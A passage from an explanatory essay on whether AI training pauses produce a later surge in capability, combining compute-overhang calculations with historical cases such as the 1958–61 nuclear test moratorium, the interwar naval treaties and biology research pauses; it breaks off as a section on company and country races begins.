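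The disclosure also makes the 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November harder to interpret. The delay that Amodei announced that day may well be the one in the prospectus, in which case careful investors would already have known about most of it. The shares had also opened on 19 November about 34% above the offer price of $83 and dropped below $83 by the following week, as Parekh relays from Reuters. After a fall of at least a quarter within days, the one-day rise could have many causes.

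Orders for chips and data centres would be better evidence than share prices, but they take longer to show an effect. The $3 trillion figure for the five companies' commitments comes mostly from financial reports for periods that ended by September, and Microsoft's figures date from June, so it is almost no help in judging how the companies responded to calls for a slowdown. Anthropic's own commitments seem to have grown. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the October version of its filing, compared with $900.9 billion in the 10 November version, though part of the difference may come from what each figure includes. There is no sign that Anthropic was planning to buy less computing power while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

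## Does capability catch up when a pause ends?

If companies keep buying chips and doing research during a pause that only restricts training, they can train a much better model when it ends than when it began. Critics of pausing expect them to do so immediately, so that capability stays flat for a year and then jumps instead of rising steadily. The calculation for a six-week delay already suggested this, because the developer made up nearly all the lost progress within a year. A longer pause leads to a larger jump because chips and software have more time to improve.

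### How an overhang builds up

While a ban on large runs lasts, chips get cheaper and methods improve. When the ban ends, a developer can use both improvements in its first run. Its rivals can do the same, and no developer wants to be last, so they all start immediately and spend as much as they can.

The size of the jump after a pause depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year (range 1.25 to 1.47) and that algorithms improve threefold a year (range 2 to 6). At those rates, the same money would buy a run with about 4 times the effective compute after a one-year pause and about 66 times after three years. Chips would account for a factor of only 2.5 in the three-year figure. People who worry about overhang sometimes assume much faster chip progress. A calculation that circulated in the 2023 debate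 assumed a new generation of chips every year, each four times better than the last, which gives a 64-fold improvement in three years.

Developers also buy more chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a developer's training cluster grew that much during a one-year pause, its first run after the pause could have 8 times the effective compute of its last run before it.

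For software, threefold a year is a cautious estimate of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 6, 7½ or 8 months. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year when the later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The data behind all these estimates are poor. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which, taken literally, implies an improvement of more than 200 million-fold a year.

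*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate, of 16- to 60-fold progress a year. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The estimate is based on the least compute anyone has used to match a given level of capability. Such progress can come partly from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a better one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance and took 3% of the compute. Distillation greatly helps developers who are behind, but a leading developer coming out of a pause wants capabilities that no model has yet, so it has no better model to distil from. The lower estimates are therefore a safer guide to its overhang.

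### Why a run that starts later can win

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated how much a developer gains by waiting to start training. In their model, the developer has a fixed budget and a deadline. It chooses when to buy its chips and start training, then keeps the same chips and methods to the end. Starting later gives it better chips and methods but less time to use them.

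Let g be the yearly growth rate of whatever improves during the wait, and L the length of the run in years. Waiting one more day makes every remaining day of training better by g ÷ 365. It also removes one day from the run, which is a fraction 1 ÷ (365 × L) of the total. The gain and the loss balance when

L = 1 ÷ g

A longer run loses to one that starts later. (For something that grows x-fold a year, g is the natural logarithm of x.)

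| What improves during the wait | g | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, on 2022 estimates | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and software, on 2022 estimates | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips, software and budgets, on 2022 estimates | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and software, on Epoch AI's later estimates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| Chips and software, if software improves tenfold a year | 2.60 | 4.6 months |

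Suppose two developers have equal budgets and the same deadline, and chips and software together improve fourfold a year. One starts training 18 months before the deadline and the other 9 months before. The second begins with chips and methods that are together 2.8 times as good. It passes the first after about five months of training, and by the deadline its run has 1.4 times the effective compute of the first developer's run.

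A developer that pauses can make up the missed work faster if methods and chips improve in the meantime. If it returns after a year with methods and chips that together make training four times as fast, it can match a nine-month run from before the pause in a little over two months.

The formula describes developers' behavior less well. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested it on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest of the limits proposed at the time, 5.4 months. But the average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date, at roughly twice the cost per FLOP of the best available. If developers were trading training time against chip quality, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter ones, but they did not. Open-source developers who answered the study's questions thought improvements were too hard to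 predict to plan around. Companies also keep their chips after a run ends, so buying early wastes less than the formula implies.

An Epoch AI researcher replied that the limit still holds as an upper bound, and that in practice developers weigh further improvement in the model against the drawbacks of releasing it late. That seems right, and better methods still make a later run cheaper whether or not anyone timed it precisely. But the old chips suggest that developers would use up the hardware part of an overhang more slowly than the software part.

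Catching up by training for longer is also becoming harder. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects run length to reach its sensible limit around 2027. After that, a developer trying to catch up quickly would need more chips.

### A one-year pause in numbers

The equation used earlier for a six-week halt, dE/dt = T × S, gives a more complete picture of a long halt. E is the effective compute behind a developer's best model, T is the FLOP the developer uses for training each year, and S is the effective compute each FLOP adds with current methods. If T is again constant and S grows tenfold a year, then without a pause E grows from 1 to 10 in the first year, to 100 in the second and to 1,000 in the third.

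Now the developer stops training for the first year while its research continues at full speed. It misses the 9 units of E it would have added that year. After that, it adds as much each day as it would have without the pause, so it stays 9 units short while E grows into the hundreds.

| Time since training resumed | E without the pause | E with the pause | Shortfall | Growth compared with normal |
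|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 10× |
| 1 month | 12.1 | 3.1 | 74% | 3.9× |
| 3 months | 17.8 | 8.8 | 51% | 2.0× |
| 6 months | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28% | 1.4× |
| 1 year | 100 | 91 | 9% | 1.1× |
| 2 years | 1,000 | 991 | 0.9% | 1.01× |

Progress resumes at ten times its normal rate because the developer's methods have become ten times as good during the pause while its best model has not improved. The rate then slows as the model improves. A year after the restart, E is within 10% of where it would have been without the pause, and the developer is about two weeks behind.

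If software improves threefold a year, the developer catches up more gradually. Progress restarts at three times the normal rate, and after a year the developer is still 22% short, or about twelve weeks behind. Slower software improvement therefore weakens the case for a rapid catch-up, while more or cheaper chips strengthen it.

### What slows the recovery

In the table, E triples in the first month after the restart, which no developer could manage because large runs often take up to 90 days. If the developer starts a new model from scratch on the day the pause ends, using the methods available that day, and trains it for 90 days, the new model has between five and six times the effective compute of the old one. E normally grows about 1.8-fold in 90 days. Training time therefore delays the recovery by some months, but it also makes the change more abrupt for everyone outside the company,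 who see nothing new for fifteen months and then a much better model.

A paused developer loses little by starting from scratch, because its old model accounts for only 1 unit of E, which is trivial once E is near 100. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, the source of the equation, treats training as one continuous run. For a tenfold cut in compute, that assumption probably understates the slowdown, but after a temporary halt it could overstate it. If a developer that had never paused would also have dropped its old model and started again on the same day, the two new models would be much the same.

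A developer that paused would probably not fully catch up, because it would know less about large runs than one that had kept training. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better for a team that did one of 10²⁷ the year before. Hardware fails, and some problems appear only at large scale. Sevilla and colleagues mention the logbook for OPT, an earlier language model from Meta, whose engineers could not keep a cluster of 128 machines training for more than a day or two at a time. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has also described many improvements that look good in small experiments and disappoint in large ones. After a year without large runs, a company would have a long list of improvements it had not tested at scale, some of which would fail.

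Nobody has a good estimate of how much this would slow developers down. They might lose a few weeks to failures at the start of the first run, or they might have to build back up in stages. The long lead times that Epoch AI expects for larger clusters would also slow the recovery.

As with the six-week delay, the largest omission is probably the help that AI gives to research, which matters more now than when people first argued about overhang. If working with old models during a pause means that software improves only fivefold in the year instead of tenfold, S ends up half what it would have been. If S then grows at the usual rate, the developer stays about three and a half months behind permanently. The fivefold figure is invented, but working with older models would certainly slow software progress.

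In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, software progress depends entirely on growth in experiment compute, and it adjusts to a change in that growth with a half-life of some months. A pause that froze experiment compute at its current level would therefore slow software progress well within a year. A pause that covers only training runs would not freeze it, so their model gives little reason to expect a slower recovery.

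### The argument about sudden jumps

A late leap in capability matters mainly if it is less safe than steady progress, and opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that it is much more dangerous. When each model is only slightly better than the last, developers can find its faults, correct them, and use well-tested models to help check new ones. A leap gives them a system far beyond anything they have studied. On this view, a six-month pause is worse than useless because it replaces some of the gradual progress people learn from with a sudden change.

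The opponents didn't think careful planning would solve the problem. A government could lift the limit slowly, but the politics of ending a pause might well be rushed or haphazard, and even with a slow release the permitted runs would grow faster than they would have without a pause. Officials might also be afraid to end the pause and keep extending it indefinitely, because they could foresee the leap and it would get larger the longer they waited.

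A more cautious position is that overhang risks a leap in capability only if two conditions hold. First, the restriction must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it. Second, progress must be able to return to its old path. Considering these conditions separately is more useful than asking whether overhang is real, because the first is a political matter and the second is an engineering one. The recovery in the table is evidence only about the second condition, and would be irrelevant to a training cap that stayed in force.

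Defenders of pausing also complain that their critics treat three claims as one: that developers will have unused chips and methods when a pause ends, that they can use them quickly, and that the harm from going faster later outweighs the benefit of going slower now. They argue that the delay comes first and is certain, while the later leap in capability is a side effect of disputed size, so the burden of argument should fall on those who think the side effect is larger. They add that a pause would weaken demand for chips, research and skilled staff. If the pause were long, this would make the overhang smaller than a simple extrapolation suggests.

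Their best point is that catching up after a pause reduces the time for safety work only if it happens faster than the progress it replaces. Suppose that without a pause, AI would have gone from roughly human level to far beyond it in two years. If developers also need two years to use up their overhang after a pause, there is no less time for safety work during that stretch. Much of that time would be lost only if they used up the overhang in months, which seemed unlikely to many people in 2023. With software improving tenfold a year, the paused developer in the table makes a normal year's progress in 3.3 months, though the time needed for real training runs would make that considerably longer.

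A pause also does the most good when danger is close. These are the delays a one-year pause causes, depending on how far away a milestone was when the pause began.

| Time to the milestone without a pause | With the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 15.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 24 months | 24.4 months | 2 weeks |
| 36 months | 36 months | about a day |

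The pause more than doubles the time to prepare for dangerous AI if it was six months away, but barely delays it if it was three years away.

The table also supports felipecalerof's worry that an early pause can shorten the critical window, his term for the period just before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose the window covers capabilities that were 6 to 12 months away when the pause started. AI would take 6 months to pass through it without a pause, but only 2.3 months after one. If the window runs from 12 to 24 months away, the time falls from 12 months to 9.1, and if it runs from 24 to 36, the time falls only from 12 months to 11.6. felipecalerof likewise expects the window to shorten most after a long pause that ends just before it opens, and the effect to fade if the window is far away.

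However, people can use the year of the pause to prepare. The first of these windows is 3.7 months shorter, but it opens after 13 months instead of 6, which leaves 7 more months to prepare before it. By this calculation, the pause would do harm only if a month in the window were more than about 1.9 times as useful as a month before it. felipecalerof thinks that preparation becomes steadily more useful as danger approaches, so a ratio like that is quite possible. If developers are already in the window when they stop, they gain time in it, but nobody can be sure where the window begins.

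### Would limits on compute make researchers more efficient?

So far S has improved at its usual rate. A limit on training might make it improve faster, because researchers who can't use more FLOP have to get more out of each one.

People who expect this think that leading developers are quite wasteful. Their researchers are busy making use of the next, larger cluster, so they take the easy efficiency gains and neglect the hard ones. Under a fixed limit, they would look harder for those gains. Some of the methods they found would also work at larger scales, and when the limit ended they would combine them with all the new chips. The leap would then be larger than the one in the table, and a developer could even end up ahead of where it would have been without a pause.

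Sceptics doubt that developers are leaving such gains untouched. A method that doubles the value of every FLOP is worth as much to a company that can grow its runs as to one that can't, and leading companies already spend heavily on finding such methods. Engineers who build large clusters also can't easily switch to inventing training methods. One reply is that discoveries depend on what researchers look for as well as how hard they look, so researchers deciding how to use twice the compute will find different things from those deciding how to use the same amount. But the first discoveries under a limit would probably be tricks that work at the permitted size and fail above it, which would improve models during the pause and add nothing to the leap in capability afterwards.

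Research since then has shown how much past progress depended on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the researchers can account for a factor of less than 100. Much of the rest comes from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. The transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI describes the researchers' extrapolation to 10²³, a factor of 100,000, as heroic.

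If most good methods work best in large training runs, a cap on run size holds back software as well as hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, once compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If they expected a cap, they might develop different methods, and the cap might then hold back software less.

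Existing measurements can't show whether capability catches up when a pause ends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a better algorithm adds the same amount of capability at every scale. Checking this would require frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute, and too few exist.

The limited evidence suggests that software can keep improving under a cap for quite a while. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely cause than methods that depend on scale. Developers can improve data, practice tasks and later stages of training without a bigger run. Software that improves several-fold a year would explain most of how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute. Distillation could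 explain more, so the case doesn't prove that scarcity breeds efficiency.

A cap would probably redirect some research towards efficiency without speeding up software progress overall. It is hard to rule out that many better methods remain undiscovered. That possibility should worry supporters of a long cap more than supporters of a short one, because such methods take time to find.

### Where the argument holds

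A delay of a few weeks creates little overhang. Methods that improve tenfold a year are 1.3 times as good after six weeks, so progress restarts about 30% faster than normal and soon returns to its usual pace. That jump is too small to be dangerous, but such a short delay is also of little use except for the work people do in the meantime.

Catch-up is a serious objection to a training-only pause that lasts a year or more, starts well before AI becomes dangerous, and ends on a single day. Research continues and chips accumulate during the pause, so the milestones after it arrive almost as early as they would have otherwise, but closer together. Each extra month of pause makes this worse until demand for chips falls or researchers run short of things they can learn from small experiments.

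After a research pause, a developer recovers much less of the lost time. Suppose training compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, but software that would have improved tenfold during a one-year pause doesn't improve at all. Progress then restarts at 2.6 times its normal rate, and the developer eventually recovers about three and a half of the twelve months, leaving a lasting delay of eight and a half. In practice, a little progress would continue during a research pause. Lifland and colleagues point out that even if companies had to use all their computing power to serve customers, they might build up training data beforehand, and their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

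A research pause could still lead to a leap in capability. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* calculates the greatest speed that AI progress could reach once AI systems do the research, and finds that pausing software improvements can raise that speed a lot if that point is near. AI researchers can then find the improvements that people didn't make, and having more chips by then can allow more AI researchers to start at once. This matters only if the pause ends before AI can do research by itself and developers then let it work at full speed.

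## What happened after earlier moratoria and arms limits?

The prediction that a rush would follow a pause rests mostly on models, but it can be checked against history, because wars, governments and scientists have halted other technologies that later resumed. Jeffrey Heninger looked for such a rush in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He found none, though one case came close. The evidence from twentieth-century arms limits is more mixed.

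### A search through other technologies

Heninger looked for a technology that improved steadily, stopped improving for some outside reason while its main input kept getting better, and then advanced faster than before. He searched 135 entries in a Santa Fe Institute database of technology performance, most of which track cost and output over time, and 21 AI Impacts case studies, most of which track record performances. In total he examined several hundred graphs.

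The closest match is the land speed record. John Cobb drove at about 370 miles per hour in August 1939, and then the war turned industry to other work. Cobb reached 394 in 1947, and the record barely moved for the next sixteen years. Craig Breedlove reached 407 in a jet-powered car in 1963 and 601 by November 1965. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service.

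Even this leap did not bring the record back to its earlier trend. The record rose by about 13 miles per hour a year between 1927 and 1939, but by only about 9 a year between 1939 and 1965, and then it stalled again. Few people spent much money on speed records. If the records had mattered more, somebody would probably have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

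The graph that looks most like an overhang shows the capacity of optical fibre, measured by how much data it carries and how far. Progress stalls, then leaps back to its old trend and follows it for another decade. The stall had a technical cause and was not imposed from outside the field. Most new generations of fibre needed one major technical change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer to arrive and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators show a similar pattern, because physicists got less and less out of each design until they found a better one.

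The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing improved a great deal in those years, so producers might have come back with much lower costs. Heninger could not find comparable cost figures from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that costs fell sharply. But drinking also depends on taxes, incomes and habits, and the ban ended during the Depression.

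Heninger concludes that overhang is uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or slower after a ban, if governments lifted it at all. He still considers overhang plausible enough to worry about. Of his several hundred graphs, he reports very few in which something outside the technology interrupted progress, and only those test for overhang. His evidence is therefore roughly one partial rebound in two or three trials.

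A reader replied on the AI Impacts site that most technologies develop no overhang because their bottleneck is research into the technology itself, but that AI's bottleneck may be computing power, which will get cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. Heninger thinks chips would improve more slowly without AI companies to buy them. Land speed records were different, because racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines. The loss of chip demand weakens the reader's point for a long, broad ban, but much less for a short pause that covers only training.

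Heninger's examples, such as faster cars, also didn't involve serious rivals who feared losing a war. Arms limits did, so they are more useful here. Four questions help compare them with each other and with limits on research: whether the inputs kept improving, whether rivals prepared for the limit to end, whether it ended suddenly, and whether the people it had held back made up the lost ground. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives the last two as the conditions for a later rush.

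### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the others did too, and all three countries then carried out last-minute tests (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The moratorium lasted nearly three years, according to the Nevada National Security Site's history of US testing. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

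The Soviet Union started again on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The test counts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and the yields, which are official Russian figures, from NRDC's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. (NRDC is the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.)

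| Year | US tests | Soviet tests | Soviet yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 6.2 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 16.2 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 86.4 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 133.8 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 0.1 |

The Soviet Union made up for all its missed tests within sixteen months. It averaged 34.5 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, slightly more than in 1958, its busiest year until then. The United States averaged 26.5 a year over the same period, compared with 32 tests in 1957 and 77 in 1958, though the 1958 figure includes the rush to finish before the halt.

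Soviet tests also got much bigger. Those of 1961 and 1962 released 220 megatons, 50 of them from a single bomb. NRDC puts that total at 77% of the yield of all Soviet tests from 1949 to 1990.

The moratorium stopped the explosions but left the weapons laboratories open, so designs kept improving. Time's *The Atom* reported that US laboratories had developed some 30 weapons since 1958 and were anxious to test them fully. One laboratory had hoped to develop one or perhaps two generations of new weapons without any tests. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) reports that Los Alamos ran a series of tiny experiments in early 1960 that released almost no nuclear energy but exposed safety faults in existing weapons. An AI company in a training-only pause would be in much the same position, able to keep improving its designs.

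The United States and the Soviet Union differed most in how they prepared to resume nuclear testing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided in July 1961 to end the moratorium, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. John Foster counts 45 Soviet tests in the 65 days from 1 September in his foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), an insider's history. Foster saw every sign of careful preparation. In a broadcast address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said the Soviet Union had prepared secretly for many months. If both the July date and Kennedy's account are right, much of the preparation came before Khrushchev's final decision.

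The United States had meanwhile dismantled most of what it needed for testing in Nevada and the Pacific. It resumed underground testing on 15 September, ten days after Kennedy authorised it. Atmospheric tests, which it needed for large weapons, did not resume until late April 1962. In the autumn of 1961, the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that a useful series on the Soviet scale would take about a year to prepare. It could test some existing designs within months but would learn little from them.

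The difference in preparation changed the two countries' relative positions. By Kennedy's count, the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests of roughly a megaton or more before the moratorium, compared with 20 for the United States. The Soviet Union then carried out 14 more in the autumn of 1961. Kennedy said the new tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union superiority in nuclear power, but had given its scientists enough data for two or three years of further work.

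The surge had other causes besides the moratorium. The Berlin crisis gave Khrushchev a motive to look threatening, and military leaders on both sides had wanted to test all along. Both governments were also still negotiating a ban, so they had reason to test while they could. Soviet testing fell sharply after the treaty of August 1963, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Soviet tests from 1964 to 1990 released a total of 38 megatons. Still, carrying out 45 tests in 65 days required a stock of devices ready to explode, and the laboratories had kept designing them during the moratorium.

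Being caught unprepared in 1961 had a lasting effect on US government policy. In his January 1963 *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy said he would not accept another indefinite moratorium. The military chiefs supported later treaties only on the condition that the country stayed ready to test, and Steeves traces a readiness requirement still in force in 2020 to the surprise of 1961.

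### The naval treaties

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building fleets of very large battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and the faster, less armoured battlecruisers), some in service and others still under construction. The treaty of February 1922 adopted most of his plan. It capped each country's capital ships, limited new ones to 35,000 tons, and halted nearly all construction of them for ten years. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt to the end of 1936.

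| | Hughes's proposed scrapping, 1921 (tons) | Capital ships kept in 1922 (tons) | Battleships begun after 1936 and completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 500,650 | 10, about 390,000 tons |
| Britain | 583,375 | 580,450 | 6, about 230,000 tons |
| Japan | 448,928 | 301,320 | 2, about 125,000 tons |

Figures for whole navies would be better, but Heninger looked and found no reliable ones. A long series of total tonnage seemed to show a rebound in the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but a naval history blogger persuaded him that the series mixed warships with supply ships and was wrong by a factor of ten in places.

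The three countries did not build enough new capital ships to replace those they had given up. Their new battleships totalled about 745,000 tons, well under half of what Hughes had proposed to scrap. The 1916 US building programme alone had called for 16 capital ships, of which the navy completed three as designed and converted two into aircraft carriers.

The quality of the ships, however, did improve. Engines, boilers and gun controls advanced throughout the halt, partly because navies kept building other vessels. The last US battleships from before the halt could make 21 knots. The first ones after it made about 28, and the Iowa class, which followed within two years, made 33. Japan's *Yamato* displaced more than 60,000 tons, nearly double the old limit. Designers who returned to battleships after fifteen years therefore had much better technology to start from, and they used it immediately.

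Navies also shifted to building ships that the treaty restricted less. It capped the size of a cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches, but didn't limit the number of cruisers. Admirals treated the maximum size as a target, and all five signatories (including France and Italy) began building cruisers close to it. By 1930 the competition was serious enough that the London treaty also limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that Britain, the United States and Japan could each have. Some countries cheated on the size limit. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded it by well over 1,000 tons.

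Aircraft carriers benefited most from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 in the long run. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of carriers each, and Japan 81,000, which left room to build a type of ship that hardly existed yet. The US Navy built its first two large carriers on the hulls of battlecruisers it would otherwise have scrapped. By 1941 carriers could do things that battleships could not, and the limit on battleships had probably sped this up by freeing money and hulls. A cap on the largest AI training runs could similarly speed up the development of methods it doesn't cover.

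Unlike the nuclear moratorium, the naval treaties ended slowly. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later, so everyone had time to prepare. Japan began designing the *Yamato* in 1934 and built submarine tenders that shipyards could later convert into carriers. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired. But a battleship takes about four years to build, so the first of the two entered service only in December 1940.

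The halt had also weakened the industries that supplied battleships. Britain had lost so much of its capacity to make heavy armour that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia in 1938. This supports Heninger's argument that a pause can hold back an input when the paused industry is the main customer for that input.

The huge fleets of the Second World War are weak evidence of what happens when an arms limit lapses. The United States had seven large carriers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and commissioned 17 more of the Essex class alone before the war ended. One commenter on Heninger's study sees this as an overhang, because aircraft had improved for years while few ships were built to carry them. But Congress authorised most of that expansion in July 1940, after France fell, and would have paid for many ships in any war with Japan. The battleships laid down in 1937, after the treaty limits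 ended, are better evidence, since the major naval powers were not yet at war with one another. But they were already rearming in response to Germany and Japan, and would have built more ships than in the 1920s anyway.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. It could not enforce its request, but scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, and to keep putting off the most dangerous experiments.

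The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within three years as fears faded. Heninger points out that the rules are still stricter today than before the pause.

The field then advanced quickly. Researchers working with Genentech, a company founded in 1976, got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and US regulators approved the product in 1982. A Harvard team with the same goal used natural human genes, which required the strictest containment, so it had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England. Genentech's researchers did well by using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines restricted less, just as the navies had done with cruisers.

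Nobody can say whether biologists made up the months lost to the recombinant DNA pause. The technique was about a year old when the pause began, so there was no earlier trend to compare later progress with. The tools kept improving, notably methods for reading DNA. The pause ended at different times for different experiments because some needed weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and scientists had to develop those first.

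In the second case, which began in October 2014, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The NIH counted 21 affected projects and later exempted 10 of them. When it lifted the pause in December 2017, a new rule required a panel of officials to review each risky proposal before the government could fund it.

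This pause led to no visible rebound. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years, and critics complained that too few were referred to it. Genetic sequencing and synthesis got cheaper throughout, so scientists returned with better tools, but they had to apply for permission one project at a time. The pause applied only to researchers who took US government money, so those with other funding could have continued. There is little sign that foreign laboratories raced to take advantage, perhaps because the experiments had no large market and many virologists doubted that they were worth the risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

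### Why temporary bans leave lasting rules

A pause is often meant to give people time to write rules, and when it succeeds, the rules remain after it ends. This happened with Asilomar, the virus pause and the 2010 drilling ban. Work resumes, but its pace depends partly on the new rules.

Temporary bans also tend to last longer than planned. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 but kept it up for a year. Heninger explains that this is common because the coalition that won a ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, and by then it only has to defend the status quo. The opposing industry has probably lost money and influence in the meantime. Legislators also get more credit for responding to a problem than for repealing an old response, and the harm done by a rule is often hard to see. Heninger cites a study of closely decided referendums in US states,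 which found that about 40% of the policies were still in force a century later.

The naval treaties and the nuclear moratorium do not fit this account, probably because their parties were rival states. A national ban lasts until the government that imposed it changes its mind, and supporters can lobby that government to keep it. Any party to an agreement between rivals can end it by leaving, and supporters in other countries have little influence over that party's government. Khrushchev needed nobody's consent to resume nuclear testing in 1961, and Kennedy then felt he had to do the same.

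Rivals can keep to a moratorium for decades if none of them much wants to do what it forbids. The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and neither country had tested again as of October 2025, when the Arms Control Association last reviewed its count. The Cold War had just ended when President Clinton extended the US moratorium, which had begun under his predecessor. Steeves describes how the laboratories learned to check old weapons with simulations and experiments that cause no nuclear explosion.

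### Which cases resemble a pause in AI training

| Case | Did inputs improve? | Did rivals prepare? | Did it end suddenly? | Was lost ground made up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | Yes | Little sign of it | No | Partly |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Yes | Soviet Union yes, United States much less | Yes | Soviet Union yes, United States partly |
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | Yes, but armour-making shrank | Yes | No, two years' notice | In quality, not in numbers |
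| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Little sign of it | No, in stages | Unclear |
| Virus experiments, 2014–17 | Yes | Little sign of it | No, case by case | Little sign of it |

Inputs improved in all five cases, so better inputs alone do not produce a rush. The full rebound came in the one case where the limit ended overnight and a participant had prepared for it. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, especially since the hostility that made the Soviet Union prepare also made it break the agreement. But they fit the idea that an overhang leads to a rush only when someone is both ready and free to use it.

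The nuclear testing moratorium is the closest parallel to a training-only pause between the United States and China. It stopped large, visible tests but not research, either side could end it in a day, and both believed that their security depended on the result. An AI rebound would be slower than the Soviet one, because a nuclear test mainly shows whether a design works, while a training run produces the model itself, so a developer would need months after a pause before it had anything new to use. The rebound could also be larger, because AI models increasingly help with AI research, whereas bombs don't help design better bombs.

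A ceiling on the size of training runs is more like the naval treaties. The experience with cruisers suggests that developers would build right up to the ceiling and put the rest of their effort into whatever it left out, such as longer practice on tasks or more computation per answer. After the ceiling ended, larger runs would have to wait for data centres if developers had stopped building them. If they had kept building, the wait would be much shorter than it was for battleships.

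The biology pauses are more like a halt that one government imposes on its own developers while it writes safety rules. They suggest that work would resume gradually under permanent restrictions, with little overhang. But recombinant DNA had almost no industry behind it in 1974, and the virus experiments never had one. AI companies have far more money at stake and would lobby hard to end a pause early, so work might resume in a much less orderly way.

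These cases are all weak evidence about a delay as short as Anthropic's, which lasted six weeks and involved a single company. The halts of 1958 and 1922 lasted for years, long enough for laboratories and shipyards to accumulate new designs, and they also bound the main rivals.

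## How does a pause change a race between companies or countries?

When one company pauses alone, as Anthropic did, its competitors carry on. How they use that time affects who leads afterwards and how careful the leader can be.

### The incentive to keep going

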